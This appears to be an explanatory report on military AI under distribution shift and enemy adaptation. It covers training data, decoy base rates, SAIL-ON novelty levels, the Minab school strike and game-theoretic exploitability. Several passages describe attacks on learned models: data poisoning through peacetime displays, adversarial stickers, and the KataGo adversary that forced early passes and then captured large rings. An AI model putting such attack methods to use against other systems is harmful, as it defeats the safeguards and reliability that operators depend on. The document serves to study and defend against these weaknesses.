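# Military AI against unfamiliar enemy tactics and against opponents who use the same AI

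## How military AI learns, and what an enemy can change

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to find targets, detect attacks, plan operations and steer weapons. Most of it now uses machine learning. To make a program that can tell a tank from a tractor, engineers collect many examples and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the known answers, rather than writing out the rules themselves. The program works well as long as it is used in situations that resemble the examples, but an enemy has a strong interest in creating situations that differ from them.

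Armed forces apply the method in at least four kinds of system. The most visible is target recognition, software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data. On a strike drone, it processes the camera feed, puts a box around something that looks like a vehicle, and can keep the drone on course toward it for the last stretch of flight if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. In Ukraine, the range at which this works has grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 km in combat, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Threat classifiers sort other kinds of signals and produce alerts. One might separate drones from birds in radar tracks, and another might separate intrusions from ordinary use in network traffic.

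Agents trained in simulated combat learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. An agent is a program that chooses moves for, say, a simulated ship. It fights a very large number of engagements, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The agent learns entirely from the simulator and its scoring rule, without labeled examples, so it also learns whatever the simulator's builders assumed about the enemy. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Turku, found that a shortage of faithful simulators and operational data makes it harder to transfer such agents to the real world.

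Decision aids give commanders assessments, forecasts or proposed plans. The newer ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text in very large collections of writing. Vasankari objects that armed forces depend on proprietary models for these aids, and that the models are poorly suited to military needs.

### One model, from images to use

Suppose an army wants a model that spots armoured vehicles from a small drone. Engineers first collect images, mostly frames of drone video, and people then mark and name each vehicle in them. Training treats these labels, called the "ground truth", as the correct answers, so if a labeller took a decoy for a tank, the model learns that such decoys are tanks. Labelling is slow. Whitty (2022), a US Marine lieutenant colonel, points out in *The Battle with Data*, an introduction for officers, that a person probably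 labelled every stop sign from which the first road-sign readers learned.

The model is a function h that turns an image x into a guess h(x), and a "loss function" L measures how far that guess is from the correct label y. Training searches a large family of functions for one that makes the average of L(h(x), y) over the collected examples as small as possible. That average includes only the collected images, and situations that appear more often count for more. If tanks under trees make up three frames in 300,000, a model can get all three wrong with almost no effect on the average. The range and frequency of situations in the data are called the training distribution, and they shape the model as much as the choice of algorithm does.

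Engineers want a model to generalise, which means performing well on images it did not train on. The opposite failure is overfitting. Whitty writes that a model trained on too many similar examples can fit them so closely that it misclassifies new data. To check for this, engineers hold some labelled images back from training and test the model on those. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a US National Academies chapter on testing AI for the Air Force, lists such hold-out tests among the defences against some attacks. But held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images. A high score then shows only that the model can handle new pictures of the same vehicles in the same war.

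The trained model gives each possible target a score between 0 and 1, and the system reports those that reach a confidence threshold, which someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, where the system reports vehicles that aren't there, and raising it produces more misses, where the system passes over real ones. No threshold removes both kinds of error unless the model scores every real target higher than every false one. The right compromise depends on the consequences of each error (a wasted drone, a dead civilian, a surviving tank) and on how many real and false targets there are.

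Engineers then copy the model onto a small computer aboard the drone. The model normally doesn't keep learning in flight. When its performance drops, engineers collect new images and train it further, starting from its existing parameters. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs far fewer examples than training a model from scratch. An army can also take a model trained on civilian photographs and fine-tune it on military ones.

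### Why war data are poor

Civilian developers could get millions of pictures of birds and stop signs from the internet, but nobody has a comparable stock of labelled radar, infrared or sonar recordings of enemy equipment. The recordings that do exist may also be poor. In one of Vasankari's studies, models that searched sonar images failed because of the quality of the sensor data. Combat footage is also hard to label, because the people labelling a strike video often cannot inspect the wreck to find out what it was.

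Secrecy on both sides makes the shortage worse. An army guards its own recordings, so its contractors and allies each train on a fraction of what exists. Vasankari proposes a partial solution called federated learning, in which each party trains on its own data and shares model updates instead of recordings. The enemy also tries to keep its equipment from being recorded. Whitty advises American units to do the same by using hangars that block radio emissions, training only under suitable light and cloud, and logging each time an adversary may have observed a given capability.

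Simulation can fill some of the gap, but a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expected. Real recordings come from earlier fighting, and the enemy may since have bought new vehicles or learned from its losses. The training data may also lack some weather conditions. The National Academies give the example of a model with no training data from below freezing, which will not be accurate in freezing weather.

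### What an enemy can change

The most obvious thing an enemy can change is its appearance. Whitty suggests that painting an aircraft a different shade, or slightly changing its radio signature, could make the data an opponent has already recorded less useful. Nets, added armour and mud can have the same effect for a vehicle, whether or not the crew meant to fool an AI.

An enemy can also bring in equipment that the AI has no label for, or use familiar equipment in an unfamiliar way. A classifier may have learned that launchers travel in convoys with certain support trucks, because they always did so in the recordings. It would then be less likely to recognize a launcher that travels alone. A force that switches from moving at night to moving by day also changes the light, shadows and heat that sensors record. An attacker may also time its attacks to help train its own models. Russia's jet-powered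 attack drones work better at night, but Russia has recently sent dozens by day. Analysts cited in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) think the purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

An enemy can defeat a model by changing the proportion of decoys, without changing how anything looks. At its chosen threshold, a model might report 90 of every 100 real vehicles and 30 of every 100 decoys. In a test with 100 vehicles and 20 decoys, it reports 90 vehicles and 6 decoys, so about 94% of its reports are correct. If the enemy then puts out 300 decoys of the same type, the model reports 90 vehicles and 90 decoys, and half of the strikes are wasted. The model still reports the same share of vehicles and of decoys as it did in the test, but the threshold that suited the old mixture no longer suits the new one.

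### Chaff over Hamburg

Militaries were developing countermeasures to each other's technology long before machine learning. By 1943 Germany had divided the night sky along British bombers' routes into boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box, ground radars tracked a bomber while a controller guided a fighter to within sight of it. The Royal Air Force responded with "Window", now called chaff, which consisted of strips of aluminium foil that return a radar echo similar to an aircraft's. The strips had to be about half the radar's wavelength. Germany's Würzburg ground radar worked at 53.5 cm and its Lichtenstein night-fighter radar at 61 cm, so strips about 27 cm long degraded both, according to O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay by an RAF officer. Both air forces already knew the principle, but each had held it back for fear that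 the other would copy it, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, even forbade work on a defence in case the secret leaked.

Just after midnight on 25 July 1943, about 746 bombers on their way to Hamburg began to drop 92 million strips, which produced radar echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. The RAF lost 1.5% of the force, compared with 7.2% in a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier.

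The advantage shrank quickly. British losses in three more raids on Hamburg within ten days were 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%. The Luftwaffe stopped steering single fighters from fixed boxes and instead broadcast a running commentary on the whole bomber stream, whose route the foil revealed. It also introduced a new airborne radar, SN-2, on frequencies that the foil did not affect, and most of its night-fighters carried the set by early 1944. In January 1944 average British losses over Germany reached 6.3%. Weather and distance also affected these figures, and O'Dell is arguing that electronic warfare mattered more than anything else in the campaign. Still, the first night's result is hard to explain without the foil, and the Germans recovered after making changes that directly countered it.

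### What is different about a learned system

An engineer could state the weakness of the German radars in one number, the wavelength, which determined both the countermeasure and the fix. Nobody has such a number for a learned model. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of parameters adjusted in training, and Whitty notes that even the designer doesn't fully know why it produced a given result. Both the owner and the enemy have to find its weak points by trial and error, and some of them are odd. In one well-known experiment, a model misread a stop sign after researchers put stickers on it that any driver would have ignored.

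Failure is also harder to notice with AI than it was with radar. Over Hamburg, German operators watched their screens fill with echoes, and British listeners heard the alarm in the controllers' voices. Everyone involved knew within minutes that something had gone wrong. But a classifier given an image of something unfamiliar will normally still return one of its usual labels, sometimes with a high score. The National Academies conclude that AI models cannot reliably detect when data fall outside the distribution they were trained on.

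Foil can only fool a radar that is switched on, but an enemy can mislead an AI weapon before it exists, because anything the enemy shows in peacetime may end up in the training data. Deliberately corrupting training data is called data poisoning. The National Academies warn that it can happen during later retraining as well as at the start, so the updates that keep a model current also give the enemy another chance to corrupt it.

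Some of the differences favour the defender. After Hamburg, it took about half a year for most German night-fighters to get the new radar, and each set had to be built in a factory. A corrected model is a file, so it does not have to be manufactured, but correcting it requires fresh, labelled examples of the new tactic. Whitty doubted that armies could easily manage such upkeep at the pace of battle.

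### How far these systems are in use

The best public evidence concerns drones in Ukraine, where AI use has grown fast. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Kyiv put on contract in 2024 definitely used AI guidance. According to Trench Art, a publication that follows the war, AI targeting spread widely among short-range explosive drones in 2025 and mid-range strike drones in 2026.

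With most of these weapons, a person still picks the target and software handles some of the other tasks. One programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, and listed tracking, assisted navigation and guidance on the final approach. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, likewise described operators identifying targets and modifying or retraining models for new settings.

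There are exceptions, and they seem to be multiplying. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators say wreckage from this and other attacks proves that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), which cites The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found the object-recognition software unencrypted and readable. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays an unconfirmed report that drones Ukrainian forces tested around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. This evidence makes it likely that both armies have at least tried such weapons, but one side's reading of wreckage and one unconfirmed report can't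 show how common they are.

Officers distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who can veto an action that would otherwise proceed. Whitty would keep a person in the loop for choosing targets, accept a person on the loop for matching weapons to targets, and limit AI to informing a commander's own decisions. American policy is looser. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but has never clearly defined the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and would forbid AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. It would also require the Pentagon's test office to establish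 that the systems work "against adaptive adversaries".

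## Distribution shift and novelty

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system is used and its training distribution. Some shift is inevitable, because no two days of a war are alike, and much of it is harmless. Whether a shift matters depends on what has changed, which is easier to specify with some notation.

As before, x is an input, such as a frame of drone video, and y is its correct label. P(x, y) is how often that input and that label occur together in the training distribution. Q(x, y) is how often they occur together where soldiers actually use the model. Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting P, and Q splits in the same ways:

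P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often an image turns up, and P(y | x) is how likely a label is to be correct for that image. P(y) is how common a class is, and P(x | y) is how likely a member of the class is to look like that image.

### Four kinds of shift

Suppose an army trains a model to recognize tanks on summer footage, then uses it in winter. The distribution of images, P(x), changes because white fields replace green ones. The probability of each label given an image, P(y | x), stays the same, since the rules for labelling a picture haven't changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It wouldn't affect a perfect model, but a real one may make more mistakes because its training included few snowy pictures.

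Class frequencies, P(y), can also change while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. This is called label shift. An enemy causes it by putting out more decoys of a familiar type.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label, P(y | x), changes. If rocket crews begin to use civilian lorries, a picture whose correct label was "civilian" last month may now show a launcher. Label shift also changes P(y | x), because a doubtful silhouette is more likely to be a decoy once decoys are common, so concept shift refers only to changes that new label frequencies alone can't explain.

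Finally, the label y can take a value that never occurred in training. For example, an armed ground robot might appear at the front when the training data contained only tanks, trucks and cars. The model has no output for the robot, so it assigns one of the old labels unless engineers have built in a way for it to abstain.

Engineers need to know which kind of shift they face because some take much more work to fix than others. For label shift, they may only need a good estimate of the new proportions, which lets them adjust the confidence threshold without changing the model. For snow, they need new pictures, but the old labels remain correct. After a concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong and will mislead the model if they stay in the training set. For a new class, the model needs a new output as well as new examples. Most real changes combine several kinds of shift. A new vehicle,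 for example, tends to arrive with new paint, in new numbers, and with crews who drive it differently.

### What a low test error guarantees

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a Lincoln Laboratory report for the Pentagon, distinguishes test error from out-of-sample error. The first is measured on held-back images, while the second is the error over everything the model may encounter once deployed. Users care about the second, but nobody can compute it in advance, so evaluators use test error to estimate it.

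A model's test error is a good estimate of its error on later images as long as both sets of images come from the same distribution, P. R_P(h) is the average error of a model h over P, counting each image as 0 if classified correctly and 1 if not. If evaluators draw n test images independently from P, the test error lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of R_P(h) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

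This is a strong guarantee about R_P, but soldiers experience R_Q, the average error over Q. Without further assumptions, the most that the mathematics offers is

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + d(P, Q)

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of situations. If d is 0.4, a model with an error rate of 3% under P may have an error rate of up to 43% under Q. And nobody knows d until Q has arrived.

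Suppose tanks under nets make up 1% of the training distribution, and a model gets 80% of them wrong but only 2% of everything else. Its overall error is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.8%, and a fair test on the same distribution will confirm that. If the enemy then covers so many tanks with nets that netted tanks appear in half the images, the error rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 41%.

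Brown and colleagues point out that only a more diverse test set reduces the bias in an estimate of a model's performance, while adding more samples just shrinks the random fluctuation. The bias is also hard to quantify when nobody knows the true range of inputs. They recommend that developers hold back entire categories of data for testing instead of random images. Evaluators can also corrupt the inputs, for example by blurring them, both at random and in the way that hurts the particular model most. They can build test sets from a new sensor or a new threat, and plot the model's error against each set's distance from the training data. Brown and colleagues would choose a model whose error rises slowly with that distance, even if it does slightly worse on familiar data.

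Brown and colleagues suggest measuring distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of log(Q/P), among other options. It is infinite if Q includes anything to which P gave zero probability, so a wholly new class cannot be plotted on such a curve. They also allow distances that experts design by hand, which avoids this problem but relies heavily on judgment. A more serious limit is that the evaluators must choose the shifted test sets, using intelligence and their own expertise. The tests therefore cover only changes that somebody on their side thought of, and an opponent can look for others. These tests are still much better than ordinary hold-out tests, and in 2021 Brown and colleagues had seen many defence projects that did not meet even standard practices.

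### One detector against three enemies

Suppose the earlier detector, which flags 90% of real vehicles and 30% of decoys, examines 100 objects. The enemy first fields few decoys, then many, and then many of a better design, which the detector flags 80% of the time.

| What the enemy fields | Real vehicles flagged | Decoys flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
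| 90 vehicles, 10 decoys | 81 | 3 | 84 | 96% |
| 40 vehicles, 60 decoys | 36 | 18 | 54 | 67% |
| 40 vehicles, 60 better decoys | 36 | 48 | 84 | 43% |

Let π be the share of real vehicles among all real vehicles and decoys, t the rate at which the detector flags real vehicles, and f the rate at which it flags decoys. The share of flags that are correct is then πt / (πt + (1 − π)f). If the enemy only adds decoys, π falls but t and f do not change, which is pure label shift.

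The better decoys cause a different problem by raising f. A flag multiplies the odds that an object is real by t/f. Against the old decoys that ratio was 3, so a flag turned odds of 40 to 60 into odds of 2 to 1. Against the new ones it is 1.125. An object picked at random is real 40% of the time, and a flag raises this only to 43%, so the detector is now nearly useless for choosing targets. Raising the threshold may not help much, because if the new decoys score almost as high as vehicles, any threshold that excludes them will also exclude many vehicles.

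The detector also produces 84 flags at both the start and the end, so a unit that watched only the number of flags could not tell a detector that is nearly always right from one that is wrong more than half the time. The unit would have to learn what the flagged objects really were, and in combat that information comes late or never.

### DARPA's eight levels of novelty

Frequencies of images and labels describe a classifier's problem well, but they are awkward for describing failures in a system that plans and acts. Such a system depends on a world model, a set of assumptions about what exists, what it can do and what the rules are. A novelty is an object, behaviour or rule missing from the system's training or world model. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme on novelty called SAIL-ON (Science of AI and Learning for Open-world Novelty), whose working group sorted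 novelties into eight levels.

Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, applied the levels to a simple simulated mission called Scenario Zero. An AI agent flying a fighter jet has to destroy an enemy ammunition store while avoiding two surface-to-air missile launchers nearby. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays constant. When the range grows, the enemy shoots the jet down. The agent doesn't recognise that anything has changed, so it keeps sending more aircraft on the same route, and the enemy destroys them too.

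| Level | What is new | Example in Scenario Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without goals | A civilian town near the target, or terrain that limits the view |
| 2. Agents | Things with goals, or their capabilities | Longer-range missiles, or an armed defender at the store |
| 3. Actions | What another agent can do | A launcher becomes mobile, or is replaced by a decoy |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relations between entities | A launcher stands closer to a no-fire site, or a sensor stops sending data |
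| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | A launcher moves toward the jet, or a sensor sends false data |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everyone | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
| 7. Goals | Another agent's aims | A launcher's crew stops guarding the store and hunts the jet |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent caused | An enemy fighter appears partway through |

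Chadwick and colleagues note that a higher level is not necessarily harder to detect or cope with, and that some novelties fit more than one level. Their example for level 8 fits poorly, since in a real war somebody would have sent the enemy fighter. The list is more useful for checking what a test programme covers than for ranking difficulty. For example, tests that use only new vehicles and new camouflage cover only levels 1 and 2.

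The upper levels also show why comparing new inputs with old ones isn't enough. A launcher whose crew has new orders looks the same in every sensor frame until it does something, even though the right response to it has changed.

Chadwick and colleagues use NATO's 1999 air war against Serbia as a historical example. Serbian missiles and anti-aircraft guns made allied aircraft fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to locate. Serbian crews also unexpectedly controlled their missiles' radar emissions. The Serbs used equipment that NATO already knew about in ways its planners had not expected, and each change affected something else in the plan.

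### When a difference matters

Chadwick and colleagues use "nuisance novelty", a term from earlier theoretical work, for a change that is technically new but probably won't affect the agent. Their example is a missile that flies 51 km when the agent's world model has missiles that reach at most 50 km. They say small variations of this kind are normal in the real world, and they leave such cases out of their main tests.

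Whether a small change matters depends on what the agent was going to do. Suppose a missile can reach 51 km instead of the expected 50 km. If the agent's route passes 60 km from the launcher, the extra kilometre changes nothing, but if it passes at 50.5 km, the aircraft is within range and can be shot down. The physical size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A sensible measure is how much worse the agent's chosen action turns out than the best action available in the changed world. Training can make the problem worse. An agent that earned a higher score for shorter routes, in a simulator where missiles always stopped at 50 km, has an incentive to fly just outside that range. Human planners would normally leave a margin because they know that intelligence estimates are rough.

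A harmless difference can also be a useful clue. If a missile flies 51 km, slightly beyond its supposed maximum range, then the supposed maximum was wrong, and the missile may be a new type that can fly 70 km. An agent that ignores every small anomaly would miss this clue, but it would never finish a mission if it treated every anomaly as an alarm.

Chadwick and colleagues propose representing the variation by drawing the missile's range R from normal distributions at three levels of difficulty: N(50 km, 2 km) for easy, N(55 km, 2.5 km) for medium and N(60 km, 3 km) for hard, where the first number is the mean and the second the standard deviation. For an agent that expects a 50 km limit, the novelty is dangerous only when the range exceeds 50 km, which would happen in half of the easy draws and about 98% of the medium ones. The researchers were starting with fixed values of 50, 55 and 60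 km and planned to move later to the distributions, which need many more runs.

Their scoring also has a weakness. The agent gets 1 for destroying the store without losses, 0.5 for aborting without losses and 0 for failing. They treat a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty. But an agent that aborts every mission would also score 0.5, so the score is evidence of detection only when compared with the agent's scores on missions where nothing has changed.

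### How fast a model goes out of date

Cybersecurity is a good place to measure distribution shift because the data are plentiful and carry dates. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined two tasks: detecting intrusions in network traffic and identifying malicious software. They found distribution shift in the standard data for both, and found that the age of the data mattered as well as the quality. If only recent data are useful, there are fewer to train on, which limits how good the model can get.

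Steier and colleagues recommend a segmentation test for any AI-based security system. In a simple version, engineers sort the data by date, divide them into segments, train on an early segment and measure performance on each later one. The rate at which performance falls is the data decay rate, which they can use to estimate the system's shelf life, the time before it needs complete retraining. For example, a hypothetical detector that starts at 96% accuracy and loses 1.5 points a month will reach a minimum acceptable level of 87% after six months. The usual random split would hide this decline because it puts examples from every month into both the training set and the test set.

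A shelf life obtained this way assumes that conditions will keep changing at about the same rate as in the past. That may be reasonable for slow changes, such as new software versions on a network, but it is much less reasonable when an opponent can choose when the change happens, because a new tactic may make an adequate model useless in a day.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) reports a more worrying result for detectors of malicious Android apps. As the gap between the training data and the test data grew, the detectors became less accurate on both ordinary samples and samples altered to fool them. In some configurations, though not all, attacks succeeded more often against the older models. Retraining on a growing pool of data reduced the loss of robustness but did not remove it. The attacks changed the numerical features that describe an app, which is easier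 than altering a working app, so the success rates may not carry over to real attackers. Still, the result suggests that an ageing model can become both less accurate and easier to fool, and that the results of a robustness test done at delivery go out of date.

RAND's other recommendation is a statistical check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a data-checking tool, gives the formula:

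KS = sup |F(x) − F_ref(x)|

For one measured feature, such as the length of a network connection, F_ref(x) is the share of old values at or below x, and F(x) is the same share for new values. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two curves. If 20% of connections used to last under a second and 55% do now, KS is at least 0.35. A system with 100 features needs 100 such tests, and at the usual 5% level about five would raise false alarms even if nothing had changed. Engineers therefore apply a stricter level to each test. DataEval supports the Bonferroni correction, which would divide 5% by 100, and a milder method that limits the proportion of false alarms among all alarms.

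The test needs no labels, so it is easy to run in the field, but it doesn't measure whether the model's answers are still right. In the decoy example, the test can be run on the detector's output, counting 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. When the enemy adds ordinary decoys, the share of objects flagged falls from 84% to 54%, so KS is 0.30. With the better decoys, the share is 84% again and KS is 0, although this is the one case of the three enemies in which most of the flags are wrong. A test on the images or the raw scores might detect the change, but only if the new decoys differ from real vehicles in some feature that the engineers chose to monitor.

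None of this shows how long target recognition stays accurate. Tanks do not change the way malware does, and an army would need a long run of dated, labelled combat images to plot the same curve. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes an often-told military case, an Air Force targeting system that a general said was right "maybe about 25% of the time" and otherwise "confidently wrong". HotHardware blames poor training on a narrow dataset, not the algorithm. That is probably right, but an army that can't get the missing data would still have the problem. The 25% figure is the general's rough recollection. It shows that a large failure happened, but not how performance falls as conditions move away from the training data.

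### Stale records and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Most of the evidence so far points to an outdated record rather than the AI error many people suspected. Failures caused by outdated records are easy to confuse with distribution shift, but they are a different kind of failure.

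The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings. Reuters (2026) reported the same explanation that day, citing two sources. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The agency still labelled it a military site in its target coding. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also says the basic problem was a record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

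Under distribution shift, a model receives a correct description of the present but handles it badly because its training did not prepare it. A stale record is a different problem, because the description is already wrong when a model or analyst uses it. An analyst can tell the two apart by asking whether the same people and software would have reached the right answer with current facts. At Minab, it seems they would have. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. An army corrects a stale record by checking the site again, and new training data would not have helped if the old entry had stayed in the database.

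Such errors also happened before AI. According to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps in 1999 and wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three people.

Later accounts of Minab describe human and organisational failures as well as old data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN officials had ignored the target-development platform's repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency".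 If that is accurate, the software had correctly marked the information as old, and people went ahead anyway.

AI's role is still disputed. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, but EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. These accounts can both be true, since software that ranks the entries in a database will pass on a wrong label. Nearly all the accounts rest on anonymous sources, and as of late October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. It remains unclear who should have verified the entry, whether the intelligence agency already held newer information, and how far the pace of AI-assisted targeting discouraged people from checking. If the pace did discourage checking, AI could be a contributing cause even if every model worked as designed.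 O'Connor's sources, who include former officials, think that the systems largely worked as designed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented the strike, and software can compare old and new images of thousands of sites faster than analysts can. But using a model to check for outdated records reintroduces distribution shift, because the model would have to recognise a converted barracks as a school in a country whose schools may look unlike those in its training data.

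## Exploitability: when the enemy looks for the weak point

Snow can hide a tank from a target-recognition model, but it falls regardless of where the model is weak. An enemy can look for the conditions in which the model does worst and then create them. Both snow and the enemy's actions cause distribution shift, but they require different measurements.

Average performance is the useful measure when conditions change by accident, but when an enemy chooses the conditions, it is more useful to know worst-case performance, the result in the least favourable situation the enemy can bring about. The model in the earlier example had an error rate of 2.8% overall but got 80% of tanks under nets wrong. The overall rate is a fair guide while crews use nets only occasionally, but 80% is a better guide once the enemy learns that nets cause errors. Worst-case performance is a bound on how bad results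 can get, and actual results will often be better because real enemies have limited knowledge and a limited supply of nets.

### Two sensors and two disguises

An invented game shows how to calculate the difference. An army has a visual sensor and a thermal sensor, and can point only one of them at a given vehicle. The enemy can either paint a vehicle so that it blends in or fit it with heat shields. The chance of detection depends on both choices:

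| | Painted vehicle | Heat-shielded vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Visual sensor | 20% | 80% |
| Thermal sensor | 80% | 20% |

Engineers train a system to choose the sensor, using records in which 90% of enemy vehicles had heat shields. On those records, the visual sensor detects 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of vehicles and the thermal sensor detects 26%, so the system learns to use the visual sensor every time. The enemy notices and paints every vehicle instead, which is its best response (the choice that does best against a known strategy). Detection falls to 20%, even though each sensor works as well as it did in testing.

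The army can protect itself with a mixed strategy, which means choosing its sensor at random with fixed probabilities. If it uses the visual sensor with probability p, it detects 80 − 60p percent of painted vehicles and 20 + 60p percent of shielded ones. At p = ½ both figures are 50%. Any other p lowers one of them, and the enemy can choose that type of vehicle, so 50% is the most the army can guarantee. The choice has to be random each time, because an enemy could predict a regular alternation.

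A strategy's exploitability is how far its result against the best-informed opponent falls below the best result that any strategy can guarantee. It is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points for the system that always uses the visual sensor, and zero for the equal mixture. The enemy's old habit was exploitable too, since it allowed 74% detection when the enemy could have held the army to 50%.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) extends the measure to both sides by averaging what each could gain from switching to its best response. With the army on the visual sensor and the enemy at 90% shields, the army could gain nothing and the enemy could gain 54 points, so the average is 27. The average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by switching alone. The paper also warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle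 agents. A test on the old records would do so here, because the visual sensor would score 74% and the equal mixture 50%.

The mixture therefore lowers the army's detection rate by 24 points for as long as the enemy keeps its old habits. As a compromise, the army could use the visual sensor 70% of the time, which would detect about 60% of the old mix of vehicles and at least 38% of any mix. The army could also watch the enemy and adjust. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that, in two very small poker games, used an opponent's previous hands to learn to exploit weak play while staying competitive against equilibrium strategies. In a war, however, the enemy could deliberately display a habit for a while and then abandon it at the right moment.

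### Beating a superhuman Go program

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Researchers can estimate it by freezing a program and training a second one, called an adversary, only to beat the first. If the adversary wins, the frozen program has a weakness, but the results give only a lower bound on exploitability because a better adversary might do more damage.

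Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, then a search examines possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

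The researchers gave their adversary "gray-box" access, which meant it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any player. The adversary started from random play and faced progressively stronger versions of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained a new adversary against the patched program.

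This second adversary exploited a different weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

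The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a terrible player and loses to amateurs. Beating a strong Go player therefore doesn't guarantee beating weaker ones. In military testing, a system's record against strong, conventional opponents may likewise reveal little about how it would do against an odd one.

People could also copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. The adversary won a few games against other Go programs too, an example of attack transfer, in which an input designed to fool one model also fools another.

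### Three defences

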